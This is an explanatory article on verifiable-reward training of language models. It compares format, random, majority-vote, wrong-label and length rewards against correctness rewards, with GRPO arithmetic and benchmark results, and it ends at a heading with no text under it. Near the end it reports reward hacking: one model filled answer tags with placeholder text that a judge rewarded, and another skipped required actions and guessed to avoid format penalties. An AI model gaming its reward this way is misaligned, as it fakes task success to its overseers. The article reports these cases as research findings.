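# How much of the gain from verifiable-reward training comes from correctness? Format, phrase, agreement and confidence rewards as controls

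## What is a control reward, and what can it show?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several solutions to a mathematics problem, the program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training algorithm makes the solutions that passed more likely. Models score much higher on mathematics benchmarks after this training, and the obvious explanation is that rewarding right answers taught them to find right answers.

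Experiments since 2025 have complicated that explanation. Researchers kept the training procedure but replaced the reward with a *control reward*, which doesn't use the known answer. Some control rewards give a point for filling in an answer box, using a stock phrase, agreeing with the model's own most frequent answer, or being confident. Others give points at random. Some models still improved, in a few cases nearly as much as with the original reward.

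### From a problem to an update

Every language model begins as a *base model*, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains, a base model continues text in the manner of its training data and is not designed to follow instructions. Further training on pairs of instructions and good responses turns it into an *instruction-tuned* model. Developers often then use human comparisons to train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which responses people prefer, and train the language model to score highly on it.

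RLVR replaces the reward model with a verification function. In *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name RLVR, this function is a program that extracts the final answer from the response, compares it with the known answer, and returns a fixed number of points for a match and 0 otherwise. Later work mostly gives 1 point for a match. This 0-or-1 score is called the *correctness reward* or ground-truth reward.

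The algorithm that turns scores into updates is usually Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Its predecessor, PPO, trained a second network of comparable size to estimate how well an answer could be expected to do. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the model's other answers to the same problem. For every problem the model samples a group of $G$ complete answers, or *rollouts*. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem; Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, a paper built around control rewards, used 16. Each rollout gets a reward $r_i$, and GRPO converts the rewards into *advantages*:

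$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The update then raises the probability of every token in a rollout with a positive advantage and lowers it for a negative one. All tokens in a rollout share one advantage, so a muddled step in a successful solution is reinforced as much as the good steps. GRPO limits how far each update can go. If $\rho$ is the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, GRPO maximizes the smaller of $\rho\hat{A}$ and $\mathrm{clip}(\rho, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}$, which removes the incentive to move $\rho$ much further than $\epsilon$ from 1 in the rewarded direction in one round. The original algorithm also penalizes drift from a reference model. Shao and colleagues removed this penalty, partly because it would have made their comparisons harder to interpret.

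If 2 of 8 rollouts on a problem are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each right rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$, and the eight advantages sum to zero. Rarer successes get larger advantages, so a single right answer out of 8 would get +2.65. Rewarding a right answer with 10 points instead of 1 would not change the advantages, because the standard deviation would grow by the same factor.

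A *format reward* instead gives 1 for any answer inside a `\boxed{}` expression, right or wrong. If 6 of the 8 rollouts comply, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is again 0.433, so the boxed rollouts get an advantage of +0.58 and the two unboxed ones get −1.73. The rest of the algorithm runs exactly as before, because no step after the advantage calculation depends on what the reward measured.

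If all 8 comply, every reward equals the mean, the standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives 0/0. Shao and colleagues set the advantage to 0 in that case, so the model learns nothing from the group. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calls these *silent groups*. Correctness rewards also produce them, whenever a group is all right or all wrong. If a model solves a problem a quarter of the time, about one in ten groups of 8 will be silent, and about one in a hundred groups of 16. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used variant of GRPO, discards silent groups and samples new problems until the batch is full. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that this requires extra generation.

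Once the model boxes every answer, it has nothing left to learn from the format reward, but the correctness reward keeps producing updates for as long as the model gets some problems right only some of the time. A control run with the format reward can therefore involve much less training than a run with the correctness reward, even if both last 300 steps.

### One group, two rewards

Suppose the checking program reads only what stands in the box, and the eight rollouts fall out as follows.

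| Rollouts | Advantage under the correctness reward | Advantage under the format reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 boxed and right | +1.73 | +0.58 |
| 4 boxed and wrong | −0.58 | +0.58 |
| 2 with no box | −0.58 | −1.73 |

Under the correctness reward, the six boxed rollouts have an average advantage of +0.19 and the two unboxed ones −0.58, so the update also reinforces boxing. Under the format reward, the two right rollouts each have an advantage of +0.58 and the other six average −0.19, so the update also favours right answers, even though the reward doesn't check whether answers are right.

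Every correctness reward contains a format reward, not just the one in the made-up group, because the program has to be able to read an answer before it can match it to anything. Shao and colleagues make the same point about rewarding matches to a deliberately wrong label, which also requires an answer the program can extract. Published recipes sometimes score form separately as well. *Tulu 3* subtracts 10 points from any response that fails to end properly. This is a sensible precaution, but it is also a second reward that has nothing to do with mathematics.

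### What the scores measure

Three benchmarks recur in these experiments. MATH-500 is a set of 500 problems from the larger MATH collection, covering subjects such as algebra and number theory. AMC takes its problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a harder high-school contest, and its 2024 and 2025 editions are used as separate tests. Each AIME edition has only 30 problems, so one problem accounts for 3.3 percentage points. Shao and colleagues average 8 attempts per problem on AMC and AIME, and Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, average 16. Averaging reduces the random variation between attempts, but the score still depends on which 30 problems the examiners chose. Even on MATH-500, a score of 50% from one attempt per problem has a standard error of about 2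 points.

The usual score is *pass@1*, the chance that a single sampled answer is right. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right. For one problem with success chance $p$, it equals $1-(1-p)^k$, so a model that solves the problem a quarter of the time has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@8 of 90%. Training that lifts $p$ to 100% adds 75 points to pass@1 but only 10 to pass@8. A model can therefore gain a lot on pass@1 by more reliably giving an answer it already found occasionally. A rise in pass@k at large $k$ is better evidence that the model can solve new problems. The trained and base models have to be compared at the same $k$. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) complain that papers often allow the trained model many samples and the base model few, then credit the training with gains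 that came from the extra samples.

The starting model matters as much as the score. Many of these experiments use Qwen2.5-Math, a family of Alibaba models whose base versions were trained on an extra trillion tokens of mathematical text. The usual comparison models are Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo. Rahman and colleagues ran most of their Llama experiments on instruction-tuned versions because the base versions did not reliably produce answers in the required format. This suggests that much of early training can go into learning the format.

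The size of the gains is also weak evidence that part of what a base model gains from RLVR may be habits that instruction tuning would otherwise supply. In *Tulu 3*, RLVR raised the MATH score of an 8-billion-parameter model from 42.0% to 43.7% after the model had already been through instruction and preference training. Shao and colleagues report a gain of 29.1 points on MATH-500 for the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The evidence is weak because the two runs differ in nearly everything.

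### Why a rise in the score is not enough

Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about 49% on MATH-500 before training with a correctness reward and about 78% after it. This gain is the effect of the whole run, which changed the format, length, style and confidence of the answers as well as their accuracy, so we cannot tell from it alone how much the correctness reward contributed.

Tu and colleagues give an example from outside mathematics. On a set of factual questions, DeepSeek-V3 gave no extractable answer 480 times, compared with 81 times for DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained by reinforcement learning. On the questions that both models attempted, accuracy also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%. A single overall score would mix the increase in questions answered with the increase in accuracy.

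A control run pulls such changes apart. It uses the same model, the same problems, the same number of rollouts and steps, and a different reward, much as a placebo in a drug trial reproduces everything about the treatment except the drug. Whatever the control run gains cannot have depended on the information that its reward lacks. Candidates for the reward differ in how much they carry about the right answer:

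| Reward | What it pays for | Link to the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | A final answer that matches the known one | Direct |
| Majority vote | A match with the model's own most frequent answer | Same as correctness wherever the majority is right |
| Confidence | Concentrated next-token probabilities | Only as far as the model is surer when it is right |
| Reasoning phrases | Chosen words or styles, such as the string "python" | Only as far as the style goes with right answers |
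| Format | Any non-empty `\boxed{}` expression | Makes an answer readable |
| Random | A coin toss | None |

The rows support different conclusions. A majority-vote reward treats the model's most frequent answer, called a *pseudo-label*, as correct. On every problem where that answer is right, the reward is identical to the correctness reward. If it matches the correctness run, the experimenter can conclude that the training did not need an answer key, but not that correctness played no part. A match from the format reward would be much stronger evidence that correctness played no part, because that reward gives right and wrong answers the same score when they are in the same box.

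A random reward, unlike a constant one, still changes the model. If a fair coin rewards 4 of 8 rollouts, those four get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. Because the rewards are unrelated to the content of the rollouts, the expected update is zero, and one would expect the model to change without improving. When Shao and colleagues set the probability of reward to zero, so that all rewards were equal, the model did not change, as the formula requires. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved. They attribute this largely to GRPO's clipping rule, which in their derivation pushes the model towards behaviour that is already likely, even when the advantages average to zero.

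Some controls reward wrong answers, but they do not belong at the bottom of the table because they still carry information about correctness. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) includes an inverted reward, equal to 1 minus the correctness reward. It contains as much information about the right answer as the original, with the sign reversed. In the group with 2 right rollouts out of 8, those two would now get −1.73. A model that improves under this reward does so even though the reward favors wrong answers. A milder version rewards matching the model's own majority answer on a problem where that answer is wrong.

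Few controls exclude correctness entirely. To build the wrong-answer reward, Shao and colleagues had to train only on problems that the majority got wrong, so the problems changed along with the reward. Rahman and colleagues drew the training data for all their rewards from problems that the model solved between 1 and 15 times out of 16, to avoid silent groups. The answer key therefore helped select the problems even for runs whose reward didn't use it. Both choices are reasonable, but they let correctness influence the controls slightly.

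### The recovered share

A simple ratio makes the controls comparable. The *recovered share* is the gain from the control reward divided by the gain from the correctness reward in the same set-up:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after control} - \text{starting score}}{\text{score after correctness} - \text{starting score}}$$

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Shao and colleagues' format reward raised the MATH-500 score by 13.8 points, their random reward by 21.4, and their correctness reward by 29.1. The format and random gains were therefore 47% and 74% as large as the correctness gain. These shares sum to 121%, so the correctness gain should not be divided into a format part, a phrase part and so on, with the remainder credited to correctness. Two controls can produce the same improvement in different ways, and either or both may have contributed in the correctness run. For the same reason,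 a format share of 47% does not mean that format makes up 47% of what the model learned in the correctness run.

Shao and colleagues also publish the Partial Contribution Score. They group the test problems by whether the model used code before and after training, then calculate how much of one run's gain came from each group. The groups do not overlap, so these scores do sum to 100%. They show where in the test a gain occurred, while a recovered share shows whether some other reward could have produced a gain as large.

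The share supports one firm inference, an upper limit on how much of the gain needed the correctness signal. If the best available control recovers 70% of the gain, at most 30% needed that signal in that set-up, and a better control might lower the figure further. The limit holds only within measurement error, and the error in the share grows quickly when its denominator, the gain from the correctness reward, is small. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the 70-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* scored 93.5% both before and after RLVR, so the share is undefined. The share also depends on when it is measured. The random reward worked more slowly than the others in Shao and colleagues' runs, so an early measurement would have given it a lower share than the final one. The starting score is subtracted in both the numerator and the denominator. If it is too low, as Chandak, Goel and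 Prabhu argue it was in several papers, the share for a control that falls short of correctness comes out too high.

Two models with similar accuracy near the end of training may also work in quite different ways. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code while solving a problem, even though it can't run the code. Shao and colleagues found that every reward made this more common at first. Under the correctness reward it later became less common while accuracy kept rising, but under the format and random rewards it persisted.

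The share of the gain that comes from correctness depends on the model. The rewards that lifted Qwen2.5-Math mostly left the OLMo and Llama models flat or made them worse, which is why the conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as "diagnostic controls" and testing on several model families. Rahman and colleagues trace the difference to pretraining. After further pretraining on mathematics, a Llama model responded to reinforcement learning more like Qwen. If a format reward matches a correctness reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, that is evidence about a model with that pretraining history. A new method that beats the starting score on that model may do no better than a format reward that only checks for a boxed answer.

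## How much does each reward gain on the same model?

In the main experiment of *Spurious Rewards*, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a public collection of mathematics problems with known answers. Only the reward changed between runs. At each step the model attempted 64 problems 16 times each, and the algorithm made eight updates from the resulting 1,024 rollouts. A full run of 300 steps therefore used about 307,000 rollouts and took roughly a day on eight A100 GPUs.

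### How the researchers built the rewards

For the majority-vote reward, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each problem before training and used the most frequent one as the label for the whole run. If that answer was wrong, the reward kept reinforcing it until the end. But because the labels were fixed, the model could not make them worse by drifting towards its own mistakes.

The standard prompt for Qwen2.5-Math already includes an instruction to put the final answer in a box, so the format reward mostly trains the model to follow that instruction. The random reward gives each rollout 1 point with 50% probability.

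The wrong-label reward covers only the problems where the model's majority answer was wrong, and it rewards responses that match that answer. The model gives this wrong answer often enough to earn some reward. If the labels had been arbitrary wrong numbers, the model would almost never have matched them, and nearly every group would have earned no reward.

They also report a run of one-example RL, which uses the correctness reward on a single problem. It needs a known answer, though only one, so it is not a control reward.

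### Gains on MATH-500

Every run started from a score of 49.4%, a figure Chandak and colleagues dispute. The table shows each reward's gain halfway through training and at the end, both in percentage points and as a share of the correctness reward's gain at the same step.

| Reward | Gain at step 150 | Recovered share | Gain at step 300 | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 28.8 | 100% | 29.1 | 100% |
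| Majority vote | 27.0 | 94% | 27.1 | 93% |
| Correctness, one problem only | not reported | – | 26.0 | 89% |
| Wrong labels | 24.2 | 84% | 24.1 | 83% |
| Random | 15.6 | 54% | 21.4 | 74% |
| Format | 22.0 | 76% | 13.8 | 47% |

The standard error on MATH-500 is about 2 points, which corresponds to about 7 percentage points of recovered share. The gap between majority vote and correctness is no larger than that, so we can't conclude from MATH-500 that the answer key added anything to the majority labels on this model. The gaps for the random and format rewards are much too large to be explained by this error.

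Oddly, the random reward, which has no link to right answers, finished 7.6 points ahead of the format reward. The format reward had led at step 150, but its run then fell from 71.4% to 63.2% while the random run rose from 65.0% to 70.8%. None of the other three runs moved by more than 0.3 points. The step-150 scores appear to be single evaluations, whereas the final ones are smoothed over ten steps, but this difference could not produce a fall of 8.2 points.

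So the format reward recovered about three quarters of the correctness gain if training stopped at step 150, but only about half if it continued. The decline shows that the reward was still changing the model late in the run. If every rollout had contained a box by then, all the rollouts in each group would have earned the same reward, and the model would have stopped changing. Because the format reward is the same for right and wrong answers, finding the better stopping point requires a test with an answer key.

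At both steps, the better of the two rewards that ignore the answer reached about 71%, some 7 points short of the correctness run. I would put more weight on this figure because it barely changes with the stopping point. By the same reasoning as for the recovered share, at most about a quarter of the 29-point gain needed any information about right answers.

The table uses numbers from the later, full version of the paper, which differ from those in summaries written around its first release. An early figure by Shao and colleagues put the format gain at 16.4 points. Nathan Lambert, a co-author, gave gains of 19.8 points for format, 15.8 for random and 24.6 for correctness in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*. By Lambert's numbers, the format reward gained 80% as much as the correctness reward and the random reward 64% as much. These shares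 seem closer to the table's step 150 than its step 300.

All of these runs are small. Shao and colleagues interpret RLVR as bringing out abilities the base model already has, but they limit this interpretation to training on the scale of open-source projects. Lambert expects that much larger runs will eventually teach models new behavior. The correctness run gained only 0.3 points on MATH-500 in its second half, so doubling the length of that run alone would probably not have changed the shares much. But this experiment doesn't show what a hundred times the compute would do.

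### The random and wrong-label rewards

The random and wrong-label rewards are the floor of this comparison, yet both produce surprisingly large gains. Shao and colleagues tried random rewards with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%, and each run eventually gained 15 to 20 points, so the probability hardly matters. At 0.1%, only about one of the 64 groups in each step contains a rewarded rollout, and the others provide no training signal. They attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping term, but Chen et al. (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute that this is enough, because they find that clipping makes the model more confident and that greater confidence alone does not improve it. For the wrong-label reward, Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the labels are close to the right answer, so a rollout that matches one may contain mostly sound reasoning. Some "wrong" labels may even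 be right. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, describe an experiment by Zhu and colleagues in which 16.4% of the labels built from a model's wrong answers turned out to be correct. In that experiment, training entirely on wrong labels led to a MATH-500 score 9.0 points lower than training on correct labels, compared with 5.0 points lower here.

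### Harder and newer problems

On AIME 2024, the correctness reward raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.3 points, the format reward by 10.3, and the random and wrong-label rewards by 10.2 each. All three controls recovered about 67% of the gain, but this agreement is imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. A gain of 15.3 points is between four and five problems and a gain of 10.2 is about three, so the correctness reward gained about one and a half problems more than the random reward.

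The results differ on AIME 2025, whose problems appeared after the release of every model in the study. Shao and colleagues report a clear advantage for the correctness reward there, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. A gain of 4.5 points is less than a problem and a half, and they caution that differences below about 2 points on AIME may mean nothing. The majority-vote reward nearly matched the correctness reward on MATH-500 but, like the other rewards, fell clearly short of it on AIME 2025.

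Shao and colleagues suspect that the newer questions are less similar to what Qwen learned in pretraining, so rewards that only bring out existing knowledge have less to draw on. Memorized test problems would produce much the same pattern. Either way, the MATH-500 shares probably overstate how well the controls would do on unfamiliar problems, but I think 30 questions are too few to estimate by how much.

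### The same rewards on other models

Shao and colleagues repeated the experiment on the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and on eight models without Qwen2.5-Math's specialized pretraining: two general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, two OLMo2 models and four Llama models. For some of these models, the table shows the starting MATH-500 score and which rewards clearly helped.

| Model | Starting score | Rewards that clearly helped |
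|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | All five, but random only after about 100 steps |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | Correctness, majority vote, format, wrong labels |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.0% | Correctness, majority vote, format, wrong labels |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0% | Correctness |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT (instruction-tuned) | 21.4% | Correctness |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | Correctness, majority vote |

The wrong-label reward can produce large gains even without specialized mathematical pretraining. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, the correctness, majority-vote and wrong-label rewards raised scores by an average of 30.6 points, more than the correctness reward alone did on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Random rewards were less dependable and helped smaller models less often. On the AMC problems, the random reward added only 4.9 points to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score. Shao and colleagues suggest that larger models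 may benefit more often because they retain more from pretraining that a random reward can bring out.

The correctness reward raised OLMo2-7B's score by 15.5 points, to about 24.5%, while the other rewards left it roughly flat or made it worse. The recovered share is near zero, compared with 47% to 93% on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Taken at face value, almost the whole OLMo gain needed a true correctness signal, although that gain was only about half as large as Qwen's. The instruction-tuned OLMo model also got worse under the format and wrong-label rewards.

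Llama3.1-8B-Instruct falls in between. It improved when the reward carried information about the answer, whether from the answer key or the model's own majority vote, and did not improve with the other rewards. The same split appeared on AIME. This makes it unlikely that majority-vote and random rewards work for similar reasons, as the Qwen results alone might suggest.

Different system prompts complicate the comparison. The Qwen2.5-Math models used their official one, which asks for a boxed answer, while all the other models had none. Qwen2.5-1.5B's starting score of 3.0% therefore probably reflects whether it presents its answers in a readable form as much as its mathematical ability. But the prompt can't explain the whole split between families, because the general-purpose Qwen models also had no system prompt and still improved under the wrong-label reward.

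Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been through reinforcement learning, barely improved with any reward, including correctness. Shao and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier training had exhausted the available gains. A control reward matches a correctness reward on such a model only because neither has much effect.

### Two published methods on ten models

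Shao and colleagues reran two published methods on all ten models to see whether the problem extended beyond their own rewards. Test-time RL, from Zuo and colleagues, trains directly on the test questions without their answers and rewards agreement with the majority answer. It recalculates the majority from the current model during training, so its scores are not comparable with those of the fixed-label run above. One-example RL comes from Yiping Wang, who also co-authored *Spurious Rewards*, and colleagues.

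Both methods produced large gains on Qwen models, similar to those from training with the full answer key, but usually none on the other families. This is more worrying than random rewards failing on Llama, because these methods were serious proposals for training with less supervision, and one-example RL even uses a correct label.

I don't think the reruns prove that the methods can't work on other models. Because of limited compute, Shao and colleagues kept the original settings for test-time RL instead of tuning them for each new model. For one-example RL, they trained every model on the same example, although according to the original paper different models may need different ones. On Qwen2.5-7B, their rerun of one-example RL raised the MATH-500 score by 13.2 points to 54.8%. The original researchers' published version of the trained model scored 71.2% in the same evaluation, a gain of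 29.6 points. Shao and colleagues say a possible cause is that they left out a term in the training loss that rewards varied output. If a detail like that can remove more than half the gain on a model where the method works, the training setup may also explain some of the flat results on Llama and OLMo.

### What the authors recommend

In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues warn that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without any real improvement in capability. They had already named six recent papers that based their conclusions about new training methods mainly or entirely on Qwen models.

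Shao and colleagues advise testing several model families and including spurious-reward baselines. A format run and a random run each take about as much compute as the run they check, but they change how a result should be interpreted. A new reward that gained 20 points on Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 300 steps would have done slightly worse than a random reward. A gain of 10 points on OLMo2-7B would be much stronger evidence that the new reward itself helped.

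## What does a reward for answer format teach?

Suppose a model solves 60% of the problems in a test but puts only 70% of its answers in the box used for grading, and right and wrong answers are equally likely to be boxed. It scores 0.6 × 0.7 = 42%. If training gets it to box every answer, it scores 60%, a gain of 18 points, without solving any more problems. If a correctness reward raised the same model's score to 66%, a gain of 24 points, a format reward that got it to box every answer would produce three quarters of that gain.

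Real models may not box their answers at random. If this one already boxed 90% of its right answers and mostly left out the box when it was wrong, its score would start at 54%, and perfect boxing would add only 6 points.

### Unread answers and unfinished ones

A missing box can also mean that the model never reached an answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses on MATH-500 ended in repetition, compared with about 2% for Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. A response that loops until it hits the token limit usually has no final answer, so it earns no format reward and gets a negative advantage. The format reward therefore also trains the model to finish its responses, which makes it more useful but doesn't make it better at mathematics.

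Models also do better in some answer formats than in others. Before any reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5-1.5B model in *R³L* (2026) scored 73.8% on GSM8K with boxed answers and 66.5% with answers between tags. A reward for boxing may help partly by moving the model towards the format it already handles best. But a habit of boxing can also lower scores, as in *RLAR* (2026), where three versions of Qwen3-8B trained with learned reward models scored 0.00 on GSM8K because they boxed their answers when the instructions required "####".

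To check whether the usual grading program was missing right answers that weren't boxed, Wang and colleagues had a second language model, QwQ-32B, judge whether each response contained the right answer, boxed or not. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B boxed 59.6% of its answers and scored 36.0% with the program and 35.8% with the judge. After 60 steps of correctness training on one problem, it boxed 97.4% and scored 69.8% with the program and 70.6% with the judge. If the untrained model had been writing right answers outside the box, the judge would have given it a much higher score than the program did. So on this model the early gain came mostly from responses that now reached a right answer. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) tested base models on multiple-choice questions and found that they mostly stated their answers in the text. The made-up model with its 18 hidden points is closer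 to those models.

### What one training problem adds to format

Wang and colleagues, who proposed one-example RL, also ran a format control, which gives 1 point whenever the program can parse a final answer. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on either 1,209 problems or one.

| Training | MATH-500 | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 17.6% |
| Format reward, 1,209 problems | 65.0% | 28.7% |
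| Format reward, one problem | 65.4% | 29.2% |
| Correctness reward, one problem | 72.8% | 35.0% |
| Correctness reward, 1,209 problems | 73.6% | 35.9% |

With 1,209 problems, the format reward recovered 77% of the correctness gain on MATH-500 and 61% of the average gain. On AIME 2024 it gained only 1.6 points, compared with 10.4 for correctness. This is roughly as expected, because fixing the form multiplies the model's existing accuracy, which started at 6.7% there. Wang and colleagues report the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks, which inflates the scores of all the trained runs, probably most where accuracy later falls.

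The single problem asks for the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The untrained model could usually do everything except the last step, finding the cube root of 2048. When Wang and colleagues trained it with a correctness reward on that step alone, it reached 65.4% on MATH-500 and 30.0% on average, 1.3 points above the 1,209-problem format run. A correctness reward on a badly chosen problem can thus teach little more than a format reward does. Training with a correctness reward on the full sail problem beat the one-problem format run by 7.4 points on MATH-500 and 5.8 on average, so it must have taught the model more than format correction.

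The same baseline helps in judging a surprising result from training with no reward. Twenty steps of training the model only to make its output more varied raised its MATH-500 score to 63.4%. Wang and colleagues suspect that this gain also came from fixing the format.

They also tried putting the example in the prompt instead of training on it. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a prompt containing the sail problem and a solution the model had written raised MATH-500 accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4%. Correctness training on the same problem reached 79.2%, so prompting produced a large part of the one-problem gain on this model without changing any weights. The choice of example matters, since a prompt with four standard examples from Qwen's evaluation code reached only 59.2%.

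### Adding a reward for length

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested whether a better answer-free reward could close the gap. Their format check is stricter than Wang's. The response must contain a box, and a symbolic algebra program must accept the contents as valid mathematics, so an empty box or `x +* 2` fails. They then add a reward for length. If $x$ is the length of the response as a fraction of the maximum, and $p$ is the preferred fraction, normally 0.5, the length reward is

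$$R_l = \begin{cases} 1-\left(1-\dfrac{x}{p}\right)^2, & 0 \le x \le p \\[2ex] 1-2\left(\dfrac{x-p}{1-p}\right)^2, & p < x \le 1 \end{cases}$$

With $p = 0.5$, a response at a quarter of the maximum length gets 0.75, one at half gets 1, one at three quarters gets 0.5, and one at the maximum gets −1. A well-formed response gets this score in addition to its format point, but a badly formed one gets at most 0, whatever its length.

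The table shows average scores on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 after training on DeepScaleR, with the recovered share in brackets.

| Model | Start | Correctness | Format only | Format and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 (87%) | 43.5 (103%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 (91%) | 56.8 (123%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 (77%) | 62.7 (78%) |
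| OctoThinker-8B (Llama) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 (59%) | 35.7 (85%) |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 (101%) | 13.7 (105%) |
| Mathstral-7B (Mistral) | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 (44%) | 31.8 (88%) |

Xin and colleagues say that models rewarded for format and length together score between 92% and 107% as high as models trained on correctness. They divide one final score by the other, so the ratio includes what the model could do before training. For the 72-billion-parameter model the ratio is 97%, but the untrained model would already get 87%. Rewarding format and length produced 78% of that model's gain from correctness training.

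The format-only column seems more informative. Its shares run from 44% to 101%, a wider range than for the Qwen models alone. On MATH-500, the format reward raised Mathstral's score only from 51.4% to 52.0%, while the correctness reward raised it to 61.8%. DeepSeek-Math rose from 1.0% to 27.4% under the format reward, a larger gain than under correctness. It probably started at 1.0% because it was failing to give readable answers, which left a lot of formatting to fix. All six models had specialized mathematical training, which may be why the format reward helped the Llama model among them but did nothing for the ordinary Llama models in Shao and colleagues' runs.

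I don't read much into the format-and-length run beating correctness on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scores come from one attempt per problem, and two extra AIME problems account for more than half of the 3.8-point lead. A version of the length reward that rises and falls in the same way, but in straight lines instead of curves, scored 51.0, below format alone. However, three other settings of $p$ scored between 55.4 and 57.4. The length term probably has some effect, particularly on the Llama and Mistral models, but these runs can't show that it replaces an answer key.

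The gains also don't depend on GRPO's clipping rule, which Shao and colleagues say caused the random-reward result. Xin and colleagues made one update per batch of rollouts, so clipping had almost no effect. When they turned it off, the format-and-length run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B still reached 55.0.

A separate comparison on MATH-500, using answers sampled with some randomness, lets us check the boxing arithmetic. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 61.7%, and 87.3% of its responses were well-formed. If badly formed responses score nothing, the model was right on 61.7/87.3 = 70.7% of the well-formed ones. That figure rises to 72.8% after format training and 77.9% after correctness training. So the format reward mostly produced more well-formed answers with about the same accuracy, while the correctness reward also made the well-formed answers more accurate.

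Ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own well-formed samples scored 71.3%, about the same as the format reward's 70.1%, so reinforcement learning isn't essential for this gain. Fine-tuning on reference solutions lowered the score to 51.3%.

### Why the signal runs out

In Xin and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding format and rewarding correctness gave almost the same results for the first 15 steps, which produced about 85% of the total improvement. The format run then barely changed through step 100. Lyu notes that Xiaomi's MiMo team also saw the model mainly adapt to the answer extractor in the first steps of reinforcement learning.

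The advantage formula predicts a plateau like this. Xin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both sampled 8 rollouts per problem. If each rollout complies with the format with probability $q$, then all 8 get the same reward, and therefore zero advantage, with probability $q^8 + (1-q)^8$. This happens in fewer than 2% of groups at 60% compliance, but in 66% of groups at 95% compliance and 92% of groups at 99% compliance.

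The few remaining updates penalize a failure much more than they reward a pass. When one rollout out of 8 fails the check, it gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each. If the failures are mostly long attempts at hard problems that hit the length limit, training discourages long attempts. That might explain why Shao and colleagues' format run lost accuracy late in training, though nobody seems to have tested it.

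A length reward lets training keep updating the model even when all eight responses are well formed. The responses almost always differ in length, so their rewards differ, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which turns even small differences into full-sized advantages. In Xin and colleagues' format-and-length run, responses got shorter for about 30 steps and then longer until step 100. The length reward has to be designed carefully. When they tried a published reward that adds points for correctness and for every extra token, 52.9% of responses exceeded the length limit by step 54.

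### Empty boxes and safe guesses

A model could answer every problem with `\boxed{0}` and collect the full format reward, even under the stricter check. The mathematical models above didn't learn to do this, probably because a full solution that ends in a box earns as much as a guess, and the untrained model mostly writes solutions. The reward doesn't favor switching to guesses unless reasoning makes a format error more likely.

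On other tasks, a format reward can teach a model to avoid actions that risk a format error. *FrameThinker* (2025) trains a model to answer questions about long videos by choosing which frames to look at, and each of these actions risks such an error. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model quickly learned to skip the actions and answer immediately, even with a random guess. The researchers dropped the format reward.

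In *Debate as Reward* (2026), a model trained to propose research ideas learned to fill its answer tags with "... your answer here ...". The reward came from a language-model judge, not a format check. The judge could see the real paper's abstract, filled in the missing idea itself, and gave full marks. Average reward stayed near zero for six epochs, then climbed to almost 1.

*What Broke & Why* recommends making a multi-part reward conditional on correctness once a model starts to exploit it. This is sensible for training, but the reward then depends on the answer key, so it can't serve as a control.

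### Removing the format reward instead

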